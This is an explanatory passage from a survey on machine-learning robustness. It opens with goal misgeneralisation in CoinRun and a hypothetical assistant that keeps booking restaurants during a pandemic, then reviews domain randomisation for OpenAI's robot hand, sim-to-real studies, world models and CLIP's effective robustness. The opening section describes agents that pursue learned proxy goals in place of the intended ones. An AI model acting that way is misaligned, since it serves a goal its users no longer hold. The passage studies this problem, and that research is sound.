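Adding variety works only if the right feature varies. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can foresee all the relevant features before a system goes into use, because many features of the world stay the same throughout training and a learned goal may depend on any of them. They imagine an assistant that learned before the Covid-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life, mostly by booking restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants, although the user would now prefer video calls. To prevent this, its designers would have had to think of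 varying whether it was safe to meet in person, which had not changed during training.

Regret-based training partly answers this objection, because regret is defined in terms of the true goal R alone, so the proxy does not have to be identified. In CoinRun, an agent that runs right and an agent that runs to the wall would both have high regret in levels where they miss a reachable coin. An adversary could select those levels even if nobody had guessed which of the two proxies the agent had learned.

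But the adversary can select only levels that the generator or the edits can produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels once the method has identified them. When they removed all such levels from the mixture and the edits could not create new ones, the regret-based methods failed too. With none in the mixture, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. Designers therefore have to decide what can vary, but this is easier than listing the proxies, because letting the coin appear anywhere tests for many proxies at once. This approach would not have helped the designers of the imaginary assistant unless their simulator included reasons to avoid restaurants.

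The second assumption is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, which can be difficult to ensure. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and the training reward was compatible with both. To train on mazes containing both objects, the designers would first have to decide which one to reward. If they chose wrongly, a regret-seeking adversary would concentrate training on the levels with the wrong reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases, and leave the problem to future work.

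If no situation that distinguishes the possible goals is available before use, the agent needs another way to handle uncertainty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention having it detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the data and deferring to a human when they disagree, though they warn that this may be too cautious if every model has to agree. It also helps only if the models have learned different goals, because CoinRun agents that had all learned to run right would still agree as they passed the coin.

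## The OpenAI robot hand: training across many randomised simulators

The CoinRun researchers could correct an agent's goal by moving the coin, because the training and test levels both came from software they controlled. A robot has to work in the real world, which no simulator reproduces exactly. Engineers can make one simulator as realistic as possible, or they can train across many randomised simulators, which is called domain randomisation. OpenAI relied on domain randomisation in two robot hand projects, in 2018 and 2019.

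### The objective

Let ξ stand for the settings of a simulator, such as masses, friction and camera positions, and let p(ξ) be the distribution from which the training program draws them. L(π; ξ) is the loss of policy π under those settings, which for an agent is its expected total reward with the sign reversed. Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the lowest average loss:

min_π E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ L(π; ξ) ]

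The program typically draws a new ξ at the start of each training episode and keeps it for the whole episode. Training in a single simulator is the special case where p(ξ) allows only one setting, and making the simulator more realistic moves that setting closer to the real one, ξ*. Domain randomisation widens p(ξ) until it should include ξ*, so no single simulator has to match reality. The objective is an average over settings, so a policy can still do badly at ξ* if similar settings are rare in training, as happened with the fixed mixtures of mazes.

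A toy example shows the drawback of a wide range. Suppose the best action under setting ξ is ξ itself, the loss of action a is (a − ξ)², and ξ is equally likely to lie anywhere between c − h and c + h. A policy that cannot infer ξ does best by always choosing c, and its average loss is h²/3. Doubling the range quadruples that loss but leaves the chosen action unchanged, so the policy gains nothing from the range now including ξ*. A policy that can infer ξ from what has happened so far can choose a = ξ and have zero loss. Real tasks are less stark, because some actions work under many settings and randomisation favours those.

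The idea predates deep learning in robotics. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces it to at least 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomising all aspects of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomising the rest. Tobin and colleagues applied the idea to images, training a detector only on simulated pictures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter.

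### Rotating a block (2018)

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a target orientation. Each time the hand succeeded, it received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations.

The simulator was a rough copy of the hand. It applied forces directly to the joints, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treated all surfaces as rigid. The researchers first calibrated it against the real hand, then randomised around many of the calibrated values. They multiplied masses by 0.5 to 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3 and joint damping by 0.3 to 3, but varied the block's size by only 5% either way. They also added noise to the policy's observations and effects that the simulator left out, including slack in the motors, delayed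 actions and small random pushes on the block.

To find out which additions mattered, OpenAI trained one policy with all of them and four others without some or all of them. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

| Training simulator | Median rotations in a row | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All randomisations | 13 | 18.8 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No randomised physics | 2 | 3.5 |
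| No added effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| No randomisation at all | 0 | 1.1 |

Results varied a lot from trial to trial. The fully randomised policy achieved 50 rotations in one trial and only one in another, so the difference between 13 and 8.5 means little. The drop to 2 or 0 is much harder to attribute to chance, especially because the researchers interleaved the trials in case the robot's condition changed. Observation noise mattered more when cameras, rather than a motion-capture system, located the block. In that setup, training without the noise reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

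Domain randomisation did not close the sim-to-real gap. The policy that reached a median of 13 on the real hand had a median of 50 in simulation. Randomisation also slowed training. Learning to rotate the block took about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of actual time) without randomisation and about 100 years (50 hours) with it. The longer run used 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics processors, according to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity*.

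The policy was a recurrent network, so it had a memory that carried information from one time step to the next. Two versions without memory in the policy reached medians of only 3.5 and 3 on the real hand, although the researchers ran those trials at different times. In a simulator without randomisation, memory made no difference. This fits the toy example, in which a policy benefits from identifying the simulator it is in. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the researchers could correctly predict from its memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

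### The Rubik's Cube and automatic domain randomisation (2019)

Choosing the ranges by hand took months of trial and error on the robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced this with automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which widens each range during training:

1. Every parameter starts at its calibrated value, with a range of zero width.
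2. The program picks one parameter, sets it to the upper or lower end of its range, draws the others from their own ranges and measures how well the policy does.
3. When it has enough measurements for that end, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the end outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the end inwards.
4. In between, the policy trains on settings drawn from the current ranges.

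Akkaya and colleagues first compared ADR with hand-chosen ranges on the block task. Both policies trained for just under 14 days with the same computing power and differed only in the distribution of simulators. On simulators drawn from the hand-chosen ranges, they did about equally well, with means of 42.5 rotations for the manual policy and 40.5 for the ADR policy. On the real hand, the ADR policy had a median of 11.5 rotations and the manual policy a median of 1, even though the manual policy had scored slightly higher in simulation.

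The manual ranges had worked in 2018, but both the robot and the simulator had changed since then. When the researchers ran the 2018 policy on the new setup, its median fell from 13 to 2. The earlier success had therefore depended partly on matching the ranges to one particular robot. A larger ADR run reached a median of 42.

For the Rubik's Cube, standard software chose the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. The researchers tested it on one fixed sequence of 26 quarter-turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, which is as hard as solving a cube from the hardest possible scramble. They also counted how often the hand got at least halfway, which corresponds to solving a scramble that needs 15 quarter-turns. Each row below covers ten trials.

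| Training | How the hand sensed the turned faces | Reached halfway | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, several months (same policy) | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

The 20% is two successes in ten trials, using a cube with built-in sensors that tracked its state. With equal training, the ADR policy averaged 3.8 moves and the policy trained with manual randomisation averaged 1.8, so ADR alone did not produce the 20% result. The best policy came from months of training on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, during which the researchers also improved the simulator and changed the network. They also used a very small L2 penalty to stop the weights from growing without limit during the long runs.

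Akkaya and colleagues also made the simulation more realistic. They corrected how the simulated fingers bend and recalibrated the hand's movements, and report that this improved performance significantly. They calibrated the cube only roughly and relied on randomisation for the rest. The camera network needed randomisation to work on real images. Without it, the network's error in judging the cube's orientation was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With it, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

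ADR is still in use. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), which tests ways for robot hands to explore, uses it to train a different hand to keep reorienting a cube.

### Missing parameters and excessive ranges

Randomisation covers only what someone has chosen to vary. When Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the hand a ball, it never managed more than a few rotations in a row. They suspected that they had not randomised any of the parameters that govern rolling, or that a ball is more sensitive to details missing from the simulator, such as the screw holes in the hand, which sometimes caught the edge of an object. Random pushes can imitate some unknown effects, and Akkaya and colleagues also used random neural networks to disturb the simulation, but neither method is likely to imitate a screw hole. Engineers also need to know which parameters are worth varying, and a 2026 study of robot arms tests several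 separately.

Very wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious. In both hand projects, the policy earned 5 points for reaching a target and lost 20 for dropping the object. This scoring favours caution when the object's slipperiness is uncertain, even if the real object would allow faster movement. Wider ranges also slowed learning when Akkaya and colleagues trained block policies from scratch with fixed ranges of four different widths, and training with ADR was faster than with any of them. They believe that if the task were hard enough and the ranges wide enough, a policy would never succeed often enough to learn at all.

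Theoretical guarantees also weaken as the number of simulators grows. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightens an earlier result by Chen and others on uniform randomisation over M clearly distinguishable simulators. The result bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one in reality. This bound grows in proportion to M³ log(MH), where H is the number of steps in an episode, so doubling the number of simulators makes it at least eight times as large, although the actual shortfall may be much smaller.

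### Fitting the range to real data

Fickinger and colleagues study a way to narrow the range using recordings from the real system. Each recording consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The method assumes that p(ξ) is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and chooses the μ and Σ that make the recordings most probable:

max_{μ,Σ} Σ_i log E_{ξ∼N(μ,Σ)} [ P_ξ(s_i′ | s_i, a_i) ]

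Σ_i sums over the recordings, and P_ξ is the probability that a simulator with settings ξ assigns to the step that actually happened. The policy then trains on simulators drawn from the fitted distribution.

Their main theorem is that, as the recordings accumulate, μ converges to the true settings ξ* and the spread shrinks to zero, so in the limit the method stops randomising. This requires that some setting of the simulator reproduces reality exactly, and that the recordings include situations where different settings produce different outcomes. A block lying still in an open palm, for example, provides little evidence about friction. If the recordings cannot distinguish between certain settings, the fit converges only to the set of distributions that explain the data equally well. If no setting matches reality, it converges to the best available match, which may still be a poor simulator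 to train in. The theorem covers only the limit of unlimited data, so it cannot be used to work out how many recordings are enough.

### Policies that estimate their context

Another option is to keep the range wide but give the policy information about the current settings. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, trained a second network to summarise recent steps as a short list of numbers, called the context, which the policy receives along with the current state. They compared three ways of training this network: to reproduce the simulator's true settings, to help predict the next state, or to improve the policy's objective. The baseline was a policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation that received only the current state.

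In the real-world test, a robot arm pushed a box to within 3 cm of a target. The researchers combined three surfaces with four differently filled boxes and made five attempts with each combination. They trained three policies for each method. The average success rates were:

| Policy | Mass and friction vary | Centre of mass varies too |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 69% | 32% |
| Context trained on the true settings | 71% | 33% |
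| Context trained to predict the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Context trained on the policy's objective | 78% | 31% |

Iannotta and colleagues claim in their abstract that context-aware policies did better in all settings, but their table supports this only for the method based on predicting the next state. The method trained on the true settings made almost no difference to the success rate. The three policies behind the 31% average varied widely. One never became competent even in simulation, while the best succeeded in 63% of attempts. They did not compare their method with a policy that has its own memory, like the one that controlled OpenAI's hand, so it is unclear whether a separate context network adds anything beyond memory.

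### Dividing the time on the real robot

Every calibration run takes time on a real robot, whereas widening a range takes only computation. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) measured this trade-off on a pendulum that a motor has to swing up and balance. A second simulator, with a hidden mass of 2.0 and length of 1.5, stood in for reality, while the training simulator started from 1.0 for both. Rizvi and Tomar used between 0 and 50 runs of the "real" pendulum to estimate the mass and length, then trained policies on ranges of up to 50% either side of the estimates. They repeated each of the 25 combinations of run count and range width ten times.

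Scores were negative, and those closer to zero were better. Without calibration or randomisation, the average score was −771. Five calibration runs raised it to about −420 and ten to −344, and more runs barely changed it. Once any calibration data were available, randomising around the estimate made the policy worse, and the widest range lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. Without calibration, training on a range wide enough to include the true values gave a score of −749, hardly better than no randomisation. Rizvi and Tomar attribute this to using one policy for the whole range, which makes it mediocre on any particular pendulum. Randomisation without calibration did help when they moved the hidden values further from the starting guess.

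Rizvi and Tomar conclude that engineers should measure what they can and randomise over the remaining uncertainty, which is roughly what OpenAI did with the hand. They did not test using the same robot time to train the policy directly on real data. Their pendulum also favours calibration, because it has only two unknown numbers and the training simulator can match it exactly. In a real robot, much of the error comes from friction, slack, delays and contact that the simulator's equations leave out, and they expect randomisation to be more useful there.

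## Two tests of simulator realism: walking robots and robot arms

Since no simulator matches a real robot exactly, engineers have to decide how much realism to build in. The results of two controlled studies seem to conflict. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) found that walking robots navigated better after training with less realistic physics. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that robot arms did better after training in a more realistic simulator.

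### Walking robots with and without simulated legs

In the navigation task, a four-legged robot starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point whose distance and direction it is given. It has a depth camera and a sensor that tracks its movement, but no map. Once a second, a neural network sets the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds. A separate controller converts these commands into leg movements.

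Truong and colleagues trained this network in two kinds of simulation. In the full-physics version, a controller set the forces at the robot's joints 240 times per simulated second, and a physics engine calculated the resulting motion and contacts. The simplified version had no leg movements. It moved the robot directly to wherever its commanded speed would take it, or left it in place if it would have hit something. Both versions used the same scanned interiors, so the experiment varied physical fidelity and held visual fidelity fixed.

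The researchers used three robot models and two simulators, Habitat and iGibson. They trained each policy three times, for three days on eight graphics processors, and tested it on 1,100 routes in 110 scenes held out from training. Policies trained with simplified motion did better overall, even when tested with full physics, which they had not encountered in training. For the A1 robot trained in iGibson, the success rate in full physics was 62.1% after training with simplified motion and 24.2% after training with full physics.

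That comparison is not entirely fair to the full-physics policies, because they were trained with one leg controller and tested with another, which was better but too slow to use in training. When the researchers repeated the test with the training controller, the simplified policies still did better in every case except the A1 trained in iGibson. The evidence that simplified policies generally do better is therefore stronger than the evidence for the specific gap of 62.1% against 24.2%.

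In the real-world test, a Spot robot from Boston Dynamics walked five routes, averaging 10 metres, through a furnished office lobby. The robot's built-in controller moved its legs. Each training method had 15 attempts, with three trained policies each trying all five routes once.

The policies trained with simplified motion completed all five routes every time. Truong and colleagues summarise the full-physics policies' success rate as 20–60%, but their results table gives averages of 40.0% for Habitat and 67.7% for iGibson. The second figure is probably a misprint for 66.7%, since no number of successes in 15 attempts gives 67.7%. The full-physics policies from Habitat also needed about four times as many commands per route as the policies trained with simplified motion, and came within 20 cm of an obstacle about 41 times per route instead of 3.

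This is a very small sample from a single room. Even if the 15 attempts were independent, a policy with a true success rate of 82% would complete all of them about one time in twenty. The results for the full-physics policies were also erratic. The policies trained in iGibson succeeded in only 20% of attempts on the same routes in a simulated copy of the lobby, far below their result in the real one. The test supports the claim that simplified training can transfer well, but it cannot show how much better it is than full-physics training in general.

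### Slow simulation and overfitting to a simulator

Truong and colleagues give two reasons for the result. The first is that simulating the legs is slow, so the policy gets less practice in the same time. In a further comparison using the A1 in Habitat, they trained the simplified policy for three days and the full-physics policy for seven. The simplified policy still got 500 million steps of practice, compared with 50 million for the full-physics policy, and did 12 points better when both were tested in full physics.

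The other reason is overfitting to the simulator, which means learning behaviour that works only because of the simulator's errors. The simulated legs could become unstable at high speed, although Spot's real legs did not. Policies trained with the simulated legs commanded lower speeds, and on the real robot these policies often got stuck near obstacles. Testing in new simulated buildings would not reveal this overfitting, because the same faulty physics applies in every building.

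Truong and colleagues therefore measure it by changing the simulator or the controller:

overfitting = success in the training simulator − success in the other simulator

For the A1, the drop from Habitat to iGibson grew with more full-physics training, from 7.8 points after 12 million steps to 26.7 after 25 million and 27.2 after 50 million. The trend was less clear for the other robots. At the same step counts, the drop was 5.7, 5.4 and 8.1 points for the AlienGo, and 14.0, 21.6 and 15.6 points for Spot.

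Overfitting would produce a growing drop, but the same pattern could appear if iGibson were the harder simulator. An untrained policy fails in both simulators, so any difference in difficulty shows only once the policy has learned something. The researchers also did not compare the two kinds of training at an equal number of steps. Their experiments therefore do not establish how much of the disadvantage came from bad physics and how much from too little training.

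Simplified motion is also inaccurate, but it gives the policy no leg physics to exploit, and engineers can correct it easily. Truong and colleagues recorded 6,000 differences between the speeds they commanded on a real Spot and the speeds it reached, then added random errors of the same size to the simplified simulator. Policies trained this way again succeeded in all 15 attempts, and a score that combines success with the directness of the route rose from about 83% to 88–89%. The correction also made the simulator more realistic, but it required only those measurements and almost no extra computation.

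### Robot arms: rendering and physics

Jin and colleagues trained vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output robot movements, on five tasks: pressing a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles. Each model learned its task by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations and used no real data. They then tested the models on real arms in more than 10,000 trials, varying the background, lighting and objects, and placing up to eight irrelevant objects on the table.

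The experiment compared three levels of rendering. The low level did not use ray tracing, a method that follows simulated paths of light to produce realistic shadows and reflections. The medium level used it with few light samples per pixel, and the high level used eight times as many samples, longer light paths and a filter that removes graininess. A fourth condition deliberately distorted the physics by cutting gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s² and friction from 0.5 to 0.001, and by making objects slightly bouncy.

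The appendix lists the outcomes of 260 real trials per policy and task, or 520 for the cup. They give these success rates, in percent:

| Training simulator | Bell | Cup | Hammer | Bowls | Bottles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rendering | 13 | 15 | 0 | 42 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium rendering | 46 | 23 | 8 | 55 | 19 | 30 |
| High rendering | 50 | 41 | 12 | 63 | 24 | 38 |
| Distorted physics | 40 | 36 | 3 | 59 | 12 | 30 |

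Going from low to medium rendering doubled the mean success rate. Jin and colleagues call the improvement beyond medium marginal, which is true for the bell but understates the other results. The mean rose by another 8 points, and success with the cup went from 23% to 41%.

Realistic physics had a smaller effect than realistic rendering. Training in a world almost without gravity or friction lowered success by only about 8 points on average, although success with the bottles halved and success with the hammer fell by three quarters. Average success may have dropped so little because the policies copied demonstrated arm movements, and reaching for a bell or a bowl looks much the same whatever the object weighs. The distortion was also so extreme that the result is weak evidence of how much it helps to refine physics that is already plausible.

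### Robot arms: randomisation

Realistic rendering alone was not enough. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues measured how much different kinds of domain randomisation contributed. Each row below gives the mean success rate over the five tasks, both in simulated scenes with unfamiliar conditions and in reality.

| What varied in training | Unfamiliar simulated scenes | Real arms |
|---|---|---|
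| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background textures | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| All five | 53% | 38% |

The policy with all five randomisations is the one that reached 38% with high rendering. Assuming the other policies in this table also trained with high rendering, realistic images without randomisation gave 7%. Crude images with full randomisation gave 15%, so realism and variety together did far better than either alone.

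The most useful variations were small changes in geometry. The table moved up or down by at most 3 cm and the camera by at most 1 cm, whereas the backgrounds came from a library of 11,000 textures. If the table is always at the same height, a policy can learn to lower the gripper by a fixed amount instead of finding the object. That movement misses when the table height changes, but it still works when only the background changes. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that spatial variation strengthens the link between what the policy perceives and how it moves.

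Mean real-world success also rose from 21% to 27% when the simulator picked a new random camera position at every step instead of once per attempt. Doing the same with the background raised it from 15% to 21%, but changing the lighting at every step made almost no difference.

The simulated tests ranked the seven training conditions in the same order as the real tests, so they would have been useful for choosing which randomisation to use. However, they predicted real success rates poorly. With all randomisations, the hammer policy succeeded in 49% of unfamiliar simulated scenes but only 11.5% of real trials.

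### Reinforcement learning on top of imitation

Jin and colleagues also let some policies practise in simulation. They first changed the model's output format and retrained it on 100 unrandomised demonstrations per task, which gave a mean real-world success rate of 5.6%. The program then ran groups of eight attempts at a task and, within each group, made the actions from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely. It discarded groups in which every attempt had the same outcome, because they gave no basis for comparison.

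After this practice, the real-world success rate was 33.4%, even though the simulator had not been randomised. With randomisation during practice, it was 42.8%, the best result in the study. Jin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation. But reinforcement learning also gave the policies far more simulated experience than the 100 demonstrations did, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. An imitation policy trained on several thousand demonstrations might have narrowed the difference.

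Practice helped least with the hammer. The best policy hit the block in 72% of unfamiliar simulated scenes but only 16% of real trials.

### Why the two results are compatible

The walking-robot study limited training time, so time spent computing leg physics left less for gathering new experience. The robot-arm study limited the number of demonstrations. A slow, realistic renderer and a fast, crude one each produced 100, so realism did not reduce the amount of data. If Jin and colleagues had fixed the computing time instead, the crude simulator could have supplied more demonstrations, and the advantage of realistic rendering might have been smaller. Computing time matters more in reinforcement learning because each new attempt has to be simulated, but they did not compare levels of fidelity there.

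The two studies also changed different kinds of fidelity. Truong and colleagues kept the scanned interiors in both conditions and removed only the leg physics, so their result isn't evidence against realistic images. The arm study varied both images and physics and found that the images mattered more. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites further evidence for realistic scenes, from work by Khanna and others in which about 200 high-quality scenes led to better policies than about 10,000 generated by a program.

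Finally, Spot, the walking robot, came with a controller that kept it upright and moved it at the commanded speed, so the policy only had to learn how the body moves through a room. Simulating the legs added computation and errors to a part of the problem that the manufacturer had already solved. Truong and colleagues expect their claim to hold for tasks that can be expressed as high-level commands, such as navigating or rearranging objects, but they consider realistic physics essential for learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers.

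### Simulators built from scans and from video

Building a realistic simulator by hand takes a lot of work for each new scene, so some researchers now build simulators from recordings of the real world. *GASE* (2026) reconstructs scenes using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, translucent blobs fitted to photographs. Policies trained on 50 demonstrations in such a reconstruction succeeded in more than 60% of real attempts, within 10% of policies trained on 50 real demonstrations. The robots did better in reality than in the simulator because its collision handling was stricter. A scanned scene can therefore look realistic while its contact physics still differs noticeably from reality.

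A learned world model replaces the physics engine with a neural network, trained on videos of robots, that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning in a world model with reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator built to resemble the same robot and its surroundings. Both started from the same policy, which had learned by imitation. Each policy made 50 attempts at each task on a real robot.

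| Task | Imitation only | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an aubergine in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The world model did better in three of the four tasks, even though SIMPLER included copies of the exact test scenes and the world-model training did not include these tasks. However, the rewards differed. In SIMPLER, the researchers gave partial credit for progress because the starting policy rarely completed most of the tasks. In the world model, another AI system judged from the generated video only whether the robot had succeeded. The comparison also doesn't test training without real data, because the world model had learned from a large collection of real robot recordings.

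World models can be unreliable about the physical effects of an action. *Ctrl-World* (2025) reports that training on generated attempts raised a policy's success on new instructions from 38.7% to 83.4%. But its developers warn that the model can fail where precise interaction matters, and they do not expect it to be accurate enough to improve a robot's performance on familiar instructions. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), researchers tried to improve policies for four real tasks using a version of Ctrl-World trained on expert demonstrations. It did not help, or made the policy worse, on two of them, packing a box and collecting pens. The researchers' own world model, WorldSync, improved all four policies and scored 12 to 24 points higher, although with 25 trials per task a 12-point difference is only three trials.

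### Contact, soft objects and the need for real data

Images mattered more than physics in the arm study, but this is not true of every task. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a marked position. The arm never grips it, so friction and the exact point of contact determine how the block slides and turns.

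The pushing policies learned from real demonstrations, either alone or mixed with simulated ones. With real demonstrations alone, they succeeded in 2 of 20 trials after 10 demonstrations, 10 after 50, and all 20 after 150. Adding simulated demonstrations raised the first two results to 14 and 19. Simulation could therefore replace many of the real demonstrations, but 10 real ones were still too few for reliable pushing.

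Wei and colleagues used a second simulator as a stand-in for reality so that they could vary the realism precisely. They trained policies on 50 demonstrations from the stand-in and 2,000 from the ordinary simulator. Matching the ordinary simulator's physics exactly to the stand-in's made the policy perform 15.5% better, while exactly matching only its appearance made the policy perform slightly worse.

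Perfect rendering lowered performance because the two simulators required different pushes, and the policy could no longer see which simulator it was in to choose the right one. Adding a label for the simulator restored the lost performance, and once the physics matched, perfect rendering helped. This problem arises only when training mixes two sources of data, so it does not apply to policies trained purely in simulation, like those in the arm study.

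Wei and colleagues also estimated how much each source of data was worth. The squared error of the policy's predicted actions on new demonstrations from the stand-in followed

error ∝ S^(−0.285) · T^(−0.587)

where S is the number of demonstrations from the ordinary simulator and T the number from the stand-in. Doubling S reduces the error by about 18%, and doubling T reduces it by about 33%. The exponents are specific to this experiment, and the benefit of more simulated data levelled off in the success rates. Wei and colleagues think this is because simulated demonstrations mainly show the policy what to do in positions that the real ones missed. Once those positions are covered, further simulated data add little, and only real demonstrations show which pushes work with real friction.

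They expect physics to matter less where the robot has a firm grip or where the hard part is recognising things. That fits the arm study, where policies trained with absurd physics could still stack bowls. It also suggests that tasks will still need real data when their outcome depends on how surfaces slide, stick or strike each other, as in pushing, hammering and fitting parts together.

Robots can still be trained with less real data. *WorldSample* (2026) supplements practice on a real robot with attempts generated by a world model adapted using data from that robot. Success averaged 82% over five tasks, compared with 56% for an established method that uses only real practice. In an insertion task, the robot reached 95% success with half as many real steps.

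Soft objects are probably even harder. The position of a rigid block takes a few numbers to describe, but a cloth can fold in countless ways, depending on its stiffness and friction, which engineers would have to measure or randomise. A simulator that treats everything as rigid cannot provide any experience of folding. The navigation, arm and pushing studies did not include soft objects, so their results do not show how much real data such tasks require.

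## CLIP and ImageNet: whether the size or the diversity of data makes image models robust

Real data are scarce in robotics, but the web holds billions of photographs, so image recognition is a good field for testing whether the amount of data or its variety makes a model robust. For years the standard training set was ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Recht and others later collected a second test set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. People are about equally accurate on both test sets, but most models trained on ImageNet were about 12 percentage points less accurate on the new one.

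CLIP, a model from OpenAI, lost only about 6 percentage points of accuracy. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. Training makes the two lists more alike for a matching image and text than for a mismatched pair. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on ImageNet to do it.

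CLIP was also unusually accurate on sketches, artworks and objects photographed from odd angles. Across seven shifted test sets, it reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. But CLIP differed from earlier models in training set size, image source, use of language and loss function, so researchers could not tell from this result alone which of these made it robust.

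### Effective robustness

A model may do better on a shifted test simply because it is better at recognising images in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that allows for this. They plotted the accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet models on the standard test against their accuracy on a shifted one, and fitted a line on axes that stretch the differences near 0% and 100%. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that this line predicts for a model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

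ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_standard(f)).

For example, suppose an ImageNet model scores 75% on the standard test and 63% on ImageNetV2, so that β(75%) = 63%. A CLIP model that also scores 75% on the standard test but 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 69 − 63 = 6 points. If β(80%) = 69%, an ImageNet model on the line with 80% standard accuracy does as well as CLIP on ImageNetV2, but its effective robustness is zero.

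A change to training can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both tests, so a high ρ alone does not make a model useful. Taori and colleagues evaluated some models trained to resist tiny image changes designed to cause errors. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, these models had an average ρ of 6.7 points. But those built on one common network were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network trained in the ordinary way.

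### More data from the same source

Taori and colleagues measured the effect of dataset size by training models on random subsets of ImageNet that kept between 1/2 and 1/32 of the images in each class. Accuracy fell on both the standard test and ImageNetV2, but the models stayed on the line relating the two accuracies, so their effective robustness did not change. Cutting the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125 did not change it either.

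Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern much more widely, in experiments with over 3,000 models. Models trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 all fell on one line, as did models with different training times, network sizes and strengths of regularisation. So on such shifts, a regulariser that improves ordinary test accuracy also improves shifted accuracy, but only by the amount the line predicts.

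A simplified mathematical model in *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) suggests why size makes no difference. There are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and each training example is yθ plus random noise. The vector θ is the direction in which the classes differ. That direction is θ₁ in the standard test and θ₂ in the shifted one. For a linear classifier with many input dimensions, the two accuracies are related by

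Φ⁻¹(acc_shift) ≈ k · Φ⁻¹(acc_standard), where k = r₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (r₁ cos(θ₁, θ)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and r₁ and r₂ measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in each test. Both Φ⁻¹ terms grow with the square root of the number of training examples, so the number of examples cancels out of k.

If k is 0.5, a model with 84% standard accuracy, for which Φ⁻¹ is 1, has a shifted accuracy of Φ(0.5), or 69%. Four times as much data from the same source doubles both Φ⁻¹ values, which raises the accuracies to 98% and 84% but keeps the model on the same line. A training source whose direction θ is closer to θ₂ would change the line. With k = 0.8, for example, a model with 84% standard accuracy would have a shifted accuracy of 79%.

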